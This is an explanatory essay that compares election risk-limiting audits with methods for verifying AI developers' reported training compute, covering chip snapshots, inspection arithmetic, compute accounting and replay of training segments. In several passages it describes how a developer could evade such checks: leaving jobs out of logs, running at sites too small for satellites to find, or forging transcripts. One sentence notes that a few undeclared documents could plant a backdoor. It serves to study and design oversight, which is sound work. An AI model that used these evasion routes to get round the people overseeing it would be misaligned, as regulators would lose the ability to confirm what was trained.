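Their security depends on voters reading the printout. In a Tennessee polling place in 2018, 47% of voters never looked at theirs, and the rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds at a ballot with 18 contests. The computer scientist Dan Wallach objects that this was not a controlled study. The lack of controls limits what the study can show about how well voters notice errors, but it matters less for a count of how many looked.

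Controlled experiments support this. Bernhard and colleagues ran a mock election in Michigan with devices rigged to change one vote on every ballot. Only 40% of participants checked their ballots without prompting, and 6.6% found the error, according to the University of Michigan's *Voters fail mock election, exposing voting machine flaws* (2020). A sign telling people to check made little difference.

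Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, measured both how many voters examined their printed ballots and how many of those noticed a change. Of their 108 participants, 25 examined the printout, and 19 of those 25 caught a change. People were much more likely to look if they received spoken and written reminders (44%) than if they did not (2%). In a follow-up, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, told 64 people that their job was to find discrepancies. They made four mistakes in 1,440 contests, most of which were unaltered. They were also highly accurate on the altered contests alone, missing three of about 224, an estimate that assumes the participants were spread evenly across the test conditions.

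So voters can catch a machine that alters votes, but most don't check. Even if every polling place matched the best figures from the 2020 experiment, with 44% of voters checking and 76% of those noticing a change, two-thirds of the altered votes would go unnoticed.

In *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) argue that more checking would not solve the problem, because a voter who notices a wrong vote can't prove it. Voting is secret, so nobody else saw what the voter touched on the screen. Suppose the machines alter 5% of ballots, a tenth of voters check carefully, and half of those notice if their ballot is wrong. Then one voter in 400 asks for a new ballot. The other altered ballots, 4.75% of the total, go into the box and shift the margin by 9.5 percentage points.

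Officials would have no good response. If they cancelled every election in which one voter in 400 complained, a small group of liars could force them to cancel any election the group disliked. An investigation might prove that someone had hacked a machine, but it could never prove that nobody had. Appel and colleagues propose two requirements that such a system fails. A voting system is *contestable* if a wrong outcome caused by its software always produces evidence that the public can see, and *defensible* if officials can publicly prove that a correct outcome is correct, whatever went wrong with the software. They recommend that everyone who can use a pen mark their ballot by hand.

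Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, replies that officials can catch cheating machines by testing them during the election. Auditors would go to randomly chosen machines, vote from a script designed to imitate real voters, and compare the printout with the script. They would keep these test ballots out of the ballot box. If the machines alter a share p of ballots, the chance that n tests catch at least one alteration is

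1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of ballots are altered, 320 tests have a 96% chance of catching at least one, however many people vote. A single misprint would prove there was a serious problem. Officials could also watch how many voters ask for a replacement ballot. In Wallach's example, 200,000 people vote and about 2,000 would normally need a replacement, so 74 extra requests would stand out. If only a tenth of affected voters noticed, the machines could alter about 740 ballots before causing 74 extra requests, which would move the margin by 0.74 percentage points.

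Stark and Xie (2019), in *They may look and look, yet not see*, argue that neither method can reliably detect faults that change an outcome. The software might alter only the ballots of people who vote slowly or use large type, and a tester who doesn't behave like them would see nothing wrong. Small contests are also hard to protect. In an example of Stark's that Wallach discusses, machines alter 14 of 2,800 ballots, and auditors would need to watch 539 randomly chosen voters, nearly a fifth of the total, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one alteration. Wallach calls the example cherry-picked, since large counties are the main users of these machines. But he also calculates that 300 tests across Harris County, Texas, would have only about a 40% chance of catching 2,000 altered ballots in the local contests of one city, Baytown.

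The two sides disagree about detection, where the defenders have a reasonable case in large elections, but they agree about correction. Wallach accepts that nobody can recover a voter's choice once a machine has changed it. He compares this to a flood that destroys the ballot boxes, after which a governor might have to order a new election. He expects the prospect of a new election to deter attackers even without a trustworthy recount, because they would gain little if officials caught them and held the vote again.

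A log written by an AI developer's own software has the same weakness as a machine-printed ballot. An auditor could add up every entry correctly and still not know what the chips did.

### Why a hand count is final

A hand count of hand-marked ballots can contain mistakes, but Hall and colleagues write that it is generally "the legal touchstone" for the true outcome. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) defines a contest's actual outcome as the one a full manual recount gives.

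Benaloh and colleagues caution that such a definition doesn't imply that the ballots are intact, that observers agree on how to read them, or that a second hand count would give the same result. The definition's authority comes partly from the law, which has to name some procedure for settling disputes.

An accurate count and legal authority together settled the 2008 US Senate race in Minnesota. The count left few disputes, and the state had a board and courts with the power to resolve them. The scanners agreed with the hand recount on 99.99% of the votes, and the State Canvassing Board could interpret all but about one vote in 10,000. That still left around 240 unclear votes out of 2.4 million in a very close race. Al Franken won the recount largely because people read some ballots differently from the machines.

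A badly designed procedure can also have legal authority. Under the New York law that Benaloh and colleagues describe, each county decided separately whether to expand its audit of a contest. If one county corrected its errors while another left opposite errors in place, the audits could turn a correct overall outcome into a wrong one, even if every county followed the rules.

### What to do about missing ballots

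Auditors sometimes go to a box for the 142nd ballot and find only 140. They can't simply draw another ballot, because the missing ones may not be missing by chance. Bañuelos and Stark (2018), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, say auditors should score a ballot they can't find as the worst ballot it could have been. In a ballot-polling audit, that is a vote for the loser. In a comparison audit, it is a vote for the loser that the machine recorded as a vote for the winner, which inflated the winner's lead by two votes.

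Suppose the manifest for Alice's election lists 9,900 ballots, but the sign-in sheets show that as many as 10,000 people may have voted. The auditors draw numbers from 1 to 10,000. If they draw 9,950, there is no ballot to fetch, so they count the draw as a vote for Bob and multiply Alice's score by 0.9. They do the same if they draw a listed ballot that isn't in its box.

A vote for Bob hurts Alice's score at least as much as the real ballot could have, so her score is never higher than it would have been with a perfect manifest. If she really lost, the chance that her score ever reaches 20 is therefore still at most 5%. Under this rule, auditors also don't have to subtract all 100 unlisted ballots from Alice's margin in advance, because they penalise her only for the ones they draw.

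Poor records make a true result take longer to confirm, without making a false one easier to confirm. If Alice has 55% of the listed ballots, the 100 unlisted ballots raise the average sample from about 600 to about 770. If 500 of the 10,000 were unlisted, her score would tend to fall, and the audit would probably run to a full count. She would still have won by 5,225 votes to 4,775 even if all 500 were for Bob.

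All of this depends on the upper bound of 10,000 being correct. If 11,000 people had voted, 1,000 ballots could not have been selected and the risk limit would be meaningless. The number of registered voters gives a loose bound, and signatures at the polling places give a tighter one. Glazer, Spertus and Stark (2023), in *Stylish Risk-Limiting Audits in Practice*, include the worst-case rule in their audit software and require a bound that doesn't come from the voting system. They write that without one, even a "full" hand count is meaningless, because nobody can tell whether it included every valid ballot.

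The rule deals with errors in the manifest, but not with forged or altered ballots, which the compliance audit covers. If the manifest lists *more* ballots than people could have cast, Bañuelos and Stark recommend an investigation, because someone may have stuffed the ballot box.

### Checking the list by sampling it

Making an accurate manifest can take more work than the rest of the audit. Batch sizes that are wrong by about as much as the margin can invalidate an ordinary risk-limiting audit, so careful officials count the ballots in every batch by hand. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, which first appeared in May 2026, estimates that this counting takes 95% to 99% of total audit time in large states at moderate margins.

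Its solution is to audit the manifest too. Officials start with a rough but trustworthy list, such as estimates from weighing each batch, and a precise but untrusted list from the voting machines. The weight estimates might be accurate to within 10%. Officials first check that the machines' figure for each batch is consistent with its weight. They then hand-count randomly chosen batches, with larger batches more likely to be picked. If every count matches the machines' figure closely enough, they can use the machines' list for the main audit.

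If batches containing 1% of the ballots had seriously wrong sizes, 300 draws would find at least one of those batches about 95% of the time. In Orange County's 2018 pilot, which had 7,096 batches, 300 draws would have meant counting about 4% of the batches. The method adds the remaining chance of a mistake, and the effect of any small errors it may have missed, to the risk limit of the whole audit.

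The rough weights are essential. If a machine listed a batch of 1,000 ballots as having only 10, a draw based on the machine's figures would almost never select it, just as it would almost never select the €1 million expense entered as €100. Weighing the batch would expose the error at once. In the paper's model, a comparison audit for California at a 3% margin takes about 1/438 of the usual time, and a ballot-polling audit takes about 1/27.

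### Five conditions for a trustworthy audit

Elections with well-kept, hand-marked ballots can meet all the conditions that a risk-limiting audit needs. For another kind of claim, an auditor would have to establish each of them separately:

1. **The items settle the claim.** Once people have read all the ballots, a fixed rule says who won. No further judgement about what the votes were for is necessary.
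2. **The auditor has a complete list of the items, or a known upper bound on their number.** The worst-case rule can make up for gaps in the list, but only if the auditor knows how large the gaps could be.
3. **Inspecting an item reveals its true value.** A hand-marked ballot shows what the voter did. A machine-printed ballot shows what the machine printed.
4. **The random choice comes after the records are fixed.** Otherwise, a cheat could correct only the records that the auditors were about to check.
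5. **A full count is feasible, and people accept its result as final.** If only this condition fails, an auditor can still limit the chance of confirming a false claim, but can't replace the claim with the truth.

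## Can an inspector sample a developer's chips and confirm the reported total?

Ballots are convenient to sample because each one records a single voter's choices and stays in its box after the election, and a count of all of them gives the result. A report of training compute has no such natural unit, so an auditor would first have to choose what to sample.

Chips are the easiest items to list, because each is a physical object with a serial number. But a chip that trained the reported model in March may have answered customers' questions in April, and an inspector can't tell what it did by looking at it. A chip-hour, which is one chip's capacity for one hour, is more like a ballot because the number available is fixed. A developer with 80,000 chips has about 700 million chip-hours a year, and counting those used for training would provide much of what an inspector needs to confirm the total.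 But a past chip-hour leaves nothing to inspect unless somebody recorded it. An auditor could also sample jobs from the developer's log, such as a fine-tuning run that took a week in May. Each entry records what the computing was for, which determines whether it counts under the EU's rules, but the entries are written by the developer being audited.

### Random snapshots and random inspections

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a design that would give past chip-hours a lasting record. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) It would work as follows:

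1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software pauses the chip and copies the part of the model in its memory. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in a different model just before each copy.
2. The chip computes a cryptographic fingerprint of this snapshot and stores it where the developer can't change it, or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The developer keeps the snapshot itself.
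3. Inspectors regularly choose chips at random from a list of all the chips the developer owns. They visit the data centre, or the developer sends the chips to a neutral site.
4. For each chip, the inspectors check the serial number, read the stored fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.
5. The developer explains each fingerprint by producing the training transcript of the run that the snapshot came from. The inspectors test whether the transcript is genuine, partly by replaying pieces of the run.

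The physical visit matters because someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features. Shavit expects most such attacks to damage the chip in ways an inspector would notice.

The parameters in a snapshot result from all the training up to that point, so a genuine transcript of that training gives the run's data, settings and total compute. A small sample of chips can be enough because a single snapshot can expose an entire training run, unlike a ballot in an election audit, which reveals only one vote.

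Suppose the developer with 80,000 chips secretly used 4,000 of them, or 5%, for a run that broke the rules. If a share q of the chips took part and inspectors examine s chips, the chance that they find at least one of the participants is

1 − (1 − q)ˢ.

With q at 5%, 45 inspections give 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or 90%. The arithmetic is the same as in a comparison audit of ballots.

### How many inspections a year

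A chip that took part may not have saved a snapshot yet, and a long run gives inspectors several chances to catch it. Shavit's fuller formula allows for both:

s = [ log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC) · (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ))) ] · Tₘ / T

The symbols mean:

- **s**: the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period
- **Tₘ**: the length of a monitoring period, in days
- **p**: the chance of catching the run that the inspectors want
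- **H**: the size of the run, in FLOP
- **a**: the number of operations one chip can perform in a day
- **T**: the number of days the run lasts
- **C**: the number of chips the developer owns
- **f**: the average number of snapshots each chip takes in a day

H/a is the size of the run in chip-days. Dividing by T gives the number of chips the run needs, and dividing again by C gives their share of the stock, which was q in the simple version. The next factor is the chance that a chip takes at least one snapshot during the period. With one snapshot every ten days on average and a period of 30 days, that chance is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%.

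Shavit's table uses those values, a 90% chance of detection, and the speed of an Nvidia H100. It gives the number of inspections needed in a year:

| Training run | Size in FLOP | Developer with 100,000 chips | Stock of 10 million chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.14×10²³ | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.56×10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model, 280 billion parameters | 9.9×10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
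| Projected model, 1 trillion parameters | 1.27×10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

The 60 is slightly too high. The formula gives about 45, and the table seems to use an approximation that works only when the run occupies a small share of the chips.

If a run uses a small share of the computing the chips could do in a year, the number of inspections needed that year is about 2.4 divided by that share. (The 2.4 is the natural logarithm of 10, for a 90% chance of detection, divided by 0.95.) A run the size of GPT-3 takes about one ten-thousandth of what 100,000 H100s can do in a year, so inspectors would need about 24,000 inspections.

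This rule doesn't depend on the length of the run. A developer could train on half as many chips for twice as long, but each chip would then face twice as many rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that stretching a run by up to 100 times lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Spreading the work across more chips for less time doesn't help the developer either.

The numbers also overstate how many inspections are needed, because Shavit assumes that the chips run at their peak speed. At 40% utilisation, a run needs two and a half times as many chip-days, which makes it correspondingly easier to find.

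Several companies could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, so Shavit also considers treating all the chips in the world as one stock. For a future with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates that catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

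The world has since passed 10 million chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify international AI agreements, puts the stock of leading AI chips at 20.2 million, citing the research group Epoch AI. If each chip is about as fast as an H100, Shavit's formula gives roughly 154,000 inspections a year for a 10²⁵ FLOP run, which would take 154 inspectors. It gives 15,400 inspections and 15 inspectors for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, and 1,500 inspections for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, above which two of the treaty proposals in the taxonomy would ban training. These figures rise in proportion to chip speed.

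So the number of inspections is manageable for large runs, and it falls as the runs that worry regulators get bigger. A fixed threshold such as 10²⁵ gets harder to police each year because the stock of chips grows while a run at the threshold stays the same size.

### Runs close to the threshold

Under the formula, inspectors are much less likely to catch a developer just over the threshold. A snapshot from before the model reached the threshold is not evidence of a violation, because the developer could have stopped training there. Shavit therefore states his guarantee for runs of at least 2H, twice the threshold, so that inspectors can use snapshots from the whole second half of the run.

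If a model actually used 1.04×10²⁵ FLOP, only snapshots from the last 4% of the run would show that it had crossed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. At a company with 80,000 H100s, inspectors would need about 600 visits a year to catch a run of 2×10²⁵ FLOP, but about 15,000 to catch this one, because the sample has to grow as the margin over the threshold shrinks. Shavit proposes setting the detection target below the real threshold, which brings in more evidence but also means investigating companies that stayed under the limit.

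The snapshot software doesn't exist yet, and many chips lack the security features it would need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. The same chips also run climate models and other non-AI work, and Shavit found no simple way to tell such work from training. Until someone finds one, he writes, some chips will have to be exempt, and the guarantee will cover only the chips that the developer allows inspectors to monitor.

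### Why a perfect sample can confirm a false total

That exemption points to a deeper problem. A developer near a threshold gains by underreporting, and the simplest way to underreport is to leave something out.

Suppose the developer's log lists 500 jobs that add up to 8×10²⁴ FLOP but omits the jobs that generated private training text, which would have added 2.4×10²⁴ FLOP. An auditor sampling from the log can't select the missing jobs, so they could check all 500 entries, find every one accurate, and still confirm a false total.

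AS 1105, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on audit evidence, lists "existence or occurrence" and "completeness" as separate claims that a company makes in its accounts. To test existence, an auditor picks an entry in the books and looks for the invoice or the goods behind it. To test completeness, the auditor starts outside the books, perhaps with a supplier's invoice or a bank payment, and checks whether the company recorded it. The existence test can expose a company that invents sales. A developer that understates its compute is more like a company that hides its debts, so an inspector would need to test for completeness.

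*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes the same imbalance between governments. A country can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it would struggle to prove that no team on its territory is doing a certain kind of work. The paper suggests that limits on computing power help somewhat, because the more of the known chips' time the declared work explains, the less is left for undeclared work. But this depends on knowing how many chips there are, and the paper acknowledges that secret chip production would make this calculation misleading.

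Baker and colleagues distinguish two ways of hiding computing: doing undeclared work on declared chips, and using undeclared chips. They argue that a system of checks is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the easier route. An auditor therefore needs both a complete list of the developer's chips and an account of what those chips did. At least some of the evidence for each must come from someone other than the developer.

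Much of this evidence already exists in some form. Ansari graded 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Near-term" in the table means a mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

| Evidence | What an auditor could learn | Readiness in Ansari's review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud companies' billing records | How many chip-hours each customer used | Usable now |
| Customs and trade data | Where shipments of chips went | Usable now |
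| Electricity use | Roughly how busy a site was | Usable now; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Visits to data centres | Which chips are there | Usable now |
| Registry of chips | Who owns each chip | Near-term |
| Location checks by signal timing | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term, if done in software |
| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | How many operations a chip performed | Needs research |
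| Snapshots and training transcripts | Which run a chip worked on | Needs research |

The evidence that is ready now is mostly about how much equipment a company has and how long it ran, and much less about what the equipment was doing.

### Finding all the chips

A list of chips is easier to build than a list of jobs because so few companies make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Shavit proposes recording each chip's identity at the factory and updating the record whenever the chip changes hands. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that such tracking, together with controls on transfers and factories, would be technically sufficient today to keep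 new chips from disappearing.

Chips already sold are harder to account for. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If someone could run a million H100s together at 40% utilisation, they would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven hours.

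Even the 15.7 million total is based only on estimates of how many chips each company has. To draw chips at random, an inspector needs a list of individual chips with their serial numbers and locations.

Inspectors visiting a data centre can check whether the registry's entries are true by drawing serial numbers from it and looking for those chips. They can also check whether it is complete by picking chips from the racks and looking them up. As with the batches of ballots, 300 random picks from the racks would have about a 95% chance of exposing a registry that left out 1% of a building's chips.

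Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could begin counting chips immediately if governments gave them access, and could install cameras to make sure the chips stay where they are. But the rack test works only in buildings the inspectors know about.

### Finding the buildings

A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it needs a lot of cooling. About 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts, and cooling them usually takes an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array beside a small building stands out in a satellite image.

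Smaller sites are hard to tell apart from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten find that a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and that 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. They rely on one open-source analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Four sites is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the result fits Koopmanschap and Barten's findings about cooling.

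A developer could pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations at a site too small for satellites to find reliably. The hypothetical developer's 4,000 H100s would draw about 4 megawatts, and they performed 8×10²⁴ operations in 58.5 days. The smallest site that satellites reliably find has roughly 10,000 H100s, which could pass 10²⁵ in a month at 40% utilisation, and a smaller site could do so by running longer.

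Electricity records have similar limits. The power company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but it could also come from an ordinary data centre, a cryptocurrency mine or a factory. A 100-kilowatt site is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out. They call detecting hidden capacity the part of verification most likely to fail as thresholds fall, and they found that eight existing proposals focused on it less than on monitoring declared sites. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images a supplement for a similar reason. A developer could build underwater, for example, though it would then have to hire one of the few companies experienced in such work, whose staff might reveal the project.

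Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret buildings. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together do the work of a large data centre.

All these works are mainly about governments checking one another, and they assume an opponent that can control its suppliers and keep inspectors out. A company would find it harder to hide chips from its own regulator, because its chip supplier, landlord, power company and bank all have records that it can't rewrite and that the regulator may be able to demand. For the regulator, finding out what a company did with its known chips is likely to be harder than finding hidden ones.

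Employees may know if a developer's report is false. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They think governments could introduce whistleblower programmes and interviews faster than any other check, though nobody knows how reliable these would be against a small, loyal group. A developer that omits a training run from its report has to trust everyone who worked on that run to keep quiet. Misclassifying a few jobs involves fewer people, some of whom may believe the classification is right.

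### Accounting for the hours

Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies, which already count chip-hours for billing, to also keep a running total for each customer and send a warning when it reaches a set fraction of a regulatory threshold. The companies would have to combine their records to catch a customer who split its work among them.

A bill doesn't show how the hours were used. Classifiers that use measurements such as power and network traffic can help, and have identified AI training with 95% accuracy. But that figure comes from tests on users who weren't trying to deceive anyone, and Ansari found no systematic tests against users who were. Even correctly identified training doesn't always count towards the reported total.

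Baker and colleagues propose a fuller check, which they call compute accounting. The auditor measures how many chip-hours a data centre supplied, works out how many the declared jobs needed, and looks for a gap. In the simplest version:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

To avoid missing hidden work, the auditor uses the highest utilisation that the developer could plausibly have achieved.

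Suppose meters confirm that the developer's 4,000 H100s ran for 58.5 days, which is 5.6 million chip-hours, and the developer declares a single job of 8×10²⁴ operations. If the auditor thinks 52% utilisation was possible, the job may have needed only 4.3 million chip-hours, leaving 1.3 million unexplained. At 52%, those hours would have been enough for another 2.4×10²⁴ operations, which would take the total past 10²⁵.

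The gap doesn't prove that the developer hid anything. The declared job would have used every hour if the chips ran at 40% utilisation, and the meters don't measure utilisation.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce this uncertainty. The auditor could model the job in detail to find the highest utilisation achievable in practice, compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce, or estimate operations directly from power. None of these methods is ready for use against a determined cheat. The relationship between power and operations depends on the type of calculation, the cooling and the weather, and Meta saw its chips' output vary by 1% to 2% with the time of day while training Llama 3. Baker and colleagues conclude that external sensors suit situations where a small amount of undeclared computing is tolerable.

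Harack and colleagues describe a way to check the computing work more directly, using devices in the data centre's network that make cryptographic commitments to the data passing between machines. They judge that rules about data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be within about five years of serious effort. That estimate is for agreements between rival states, so a regulator that only has to check a company might manage it sooner.

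Compute accounting also relies on the developer's description of the declared job. The auditor subtracts 8×10²⁴ operations from what the chips could have done, but still has to establish that the developer performed that job with the data and settings it described.

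## Can a training run be replayed in place of a recount?

If the developer kept a training transcript, with the data, settings and intermediate copies of the model, an auditor could in principle run the whole job again. Getting the same finished model would show that the recorded data and settings produced it, and the auditor could count the operations along the way. This full replay is the closest equivalent to a hand count of a training run, but it has serious practical problems, the first of which is its cost.

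### What a full replay would take

The hypothetical developer's 4,000 chips ran for 5.6 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, repeating the run would cost about $11 million, and an auditor with the same number of chips would need another 58.5 days. Frontier runs cost more. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites estimates of $60 million to $120 million for a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that Meta trained with 3.8×10²⁵ operations. At the same price per operation, a run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $160 million to $320 million. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that routinely replayed whole runs would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

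The auditor would also need the training data, the code and the model's parameters, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues assume the auditor can be trusted not to reveal them. They leave stronger protection to future work, but suggest running the check on an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust, with the developer supplying the full data only during the check. The auditor's chips must also be able to repeat the developer's calculations, which may be impossible if the developer uses its own specialised hardware.

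Even with all of this, the replay may not produce the same model. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) trained small image-recognition models, then repeated each run from the same starting values with the same data in the same order. They measured the distance between the original and repeated parameters, and divided it by the distance between two separately trained models of the same design. For the smaller model, the ratio after a full run of 78,000 steps was 0.955, meaning that an honest repeat ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. When they repeated a single step, the ratio was only 0.001.

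### Replaying pieces of the run

An auditor can therefore get much closer agreement by rerunning short pieces, each from a saved copy of the model, so that differences have no time to build up. Jia and colleagues called their version proof-of-learning. They designed it partly for ownership disputes, in which a company has to prove that it trained a model and didn't steal it. With random selection, partial replay works as follows:

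1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals. It also records the settings, the random seeds, and which data it used between one copy and the next.
2. The developer gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy and each batch of data. These commitments fix the record before anyone knows which parts the auditor will check.
3. The auditor picks segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two consecutive copies.
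4. For each chosen segment, the developer hands over the starting copy, the data and the end copy, and the auditor checks them against the fingerprints.
5. The auditor reruns the segment from the starting copy and compares the result with the developer's end copy. The segment passes if the two are close enough.

The auditor also has to check where the run began. The first copy should contain fresh random values or come from an earlier model with a transcript of its own. Otherwise a developer could leave out early training, which counts towards the EU's total.

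Developers already save copies of a large model during training so they can resume after a failure. One copy of Llama 3.1 405B's parameters takes about 810 gigabytes, so 100 copies take about 81 terabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this small compared with the storage a large cluster already has.

Partial replay can reveal undeclared training that sampling from a log of jobs would miss. If a developer leaves a job out of its log, the remaining entries can all be accurate. In a transcript, each segment starts from the parameters saved at the end of the previous one, so any undeclared training of the model would fall within a segment and change the parameters saved at its end. An auditor who reran that segment with only the declared data would not reproduce those parameters. A close match is therefore evidence that the developer did the declared work in that segment and little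 else to the model.

### What a sample of segments catches

The arithmetic is the same as for chip inspections. If a fifth of the segments are false, checking 14 randomly chosen segments has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁴) of finding at least one false one. If the hypothetical developer had divided its run into 1,000 segments of 84 minutes each, rerunning 14 of them would cost about $160,000, or 1.4% of the cost of a full replay.

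But if only one of 10,000 segments is false, an auditor who reruns 100 of them has about a 1% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to rerun 9,500, which is almost a full replay.

A large understatement of compute is hard to fit into so few segments. Suppose the developer trained on 17.3 trillion tokens and declared only 13.3 trillion. If it spread the undeclared tokens evenly over the run, every segment would be misreported, and one rerun could expose the understatement. If it packed them into a few segments, the parameters would change more than usual there, and the auditor could choose those segments to rerun. As in a comparison audit of ballots, a larger misstatement of the total must leave more evidence.

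### A cheaper test, and what it misses

Choi and colleagues looked for a test that needs little enough computing to run on every segment. The problem they address, proof-of-training-data, is to establish which data produced a given model, even if the developer can use a lot of computing to support a false story. Their test relies on the fact that a language model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. The advantage is greatest in the copy saved immediately after the model trained on the text, and then fades. An auditor can take a small sample of each segment's declared text and check whether the next saved copy shows the expected advantage.

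The experiment used GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. Using 1% of the text, the test could detect when even a small part of the declared data had been left out. Checking 1% of the text in every segment would add about 1.3% to the computing used for training, not counting any reruns.

The test can catch a developer that overstates its training, but it works less well for understated compute. When Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one segment, the test showed no difference, because an auditor can't test a model on text that nobody has declared. Rerunning the segment did reveal the addition, whether it was 50% more text from the web or 5% more text consisting of computer code. Catching understated compute therefore requires a rerun, which takes more compute than the test.

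Forged transcripts have passed early schemes of this kind. Choi and colleagues developed tests that catch the forgeries published by then, but they don't claim that their methods are provably secure. One of their defences makes the random order of the training data depend on a fingerprint of the whole dataset. If the developer later claimed to have used a slightly different dataset, the new fingerprint would produce a completely different order, which the saved copies wouldn't match. But this defence requires the dataset to exist before training starts. Their protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where much of the data is created during the run as the model generates answers and learns from the scores they receive.

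### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the answer to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

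An AI chip splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units. The order in which it combines their results can depend on which unit finishes first, and other types of chip may split the sum differently. Either can change the total slightly. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so these small differences carry into later steps. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in such effects can produce meaningfully different models.

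An auditor therefore has to allow some tolerance. Jia and colleagues set it above the largest difference that honest reruns produce and below the distance between unrelated models. In their experiments, honest reruns stayed well below that distance when a copy of the model was saved after each pass through the data (every 390 steps). Too tight a tolerance will fail honest developers, but a loose one will pass a false segment whenever the falsehood moves the parameters by less than the tolerance.

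How much this matters depends on the claim being checked. A few thousand undeclared documents add almost nothing to a compute total, so an auditor checking only that total doesn't need to detect them. But they could be enough to teach the model something dangerous or to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect additions that small.

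### Exact reproducibility

Developers could remove the need for a tolerance by making every calculation repeatable to the last bit. In 2021, Jia and colleagues tried the settings that a standard software library offered for this purpose, but the ratio for a full run of their smaller model fell only from 0.955 to 0.569. The settings also slowed training and lowered the model's accuracy by more than a percentage point. For the larger model, they didn't reduce the difference at all.

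Progress since then has been fast. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that the software used to train DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model, is deterministic end to end, meaning the same calculation on the same equipment always gives the same bits.

Determinism makes training slower, mostly in the attention step, in which a model relates each token to the others. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for this step, can lower throughput by up to 37.9%, and offers a schedule that makes the slowest part up to 1.28 times as fast. The effect on training as a whole can be much smaller. When Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s, determinism slowed training by 1.6% with text sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with sequences of 8,192. The slowdown may be larger when developers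 split each layer of a model across several chips, because the chips must constantly exchange and add up their results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the deterministic settings they tested for this exchange reduced its bandwidth by 64% to 89%, and they propose writing new software for it.

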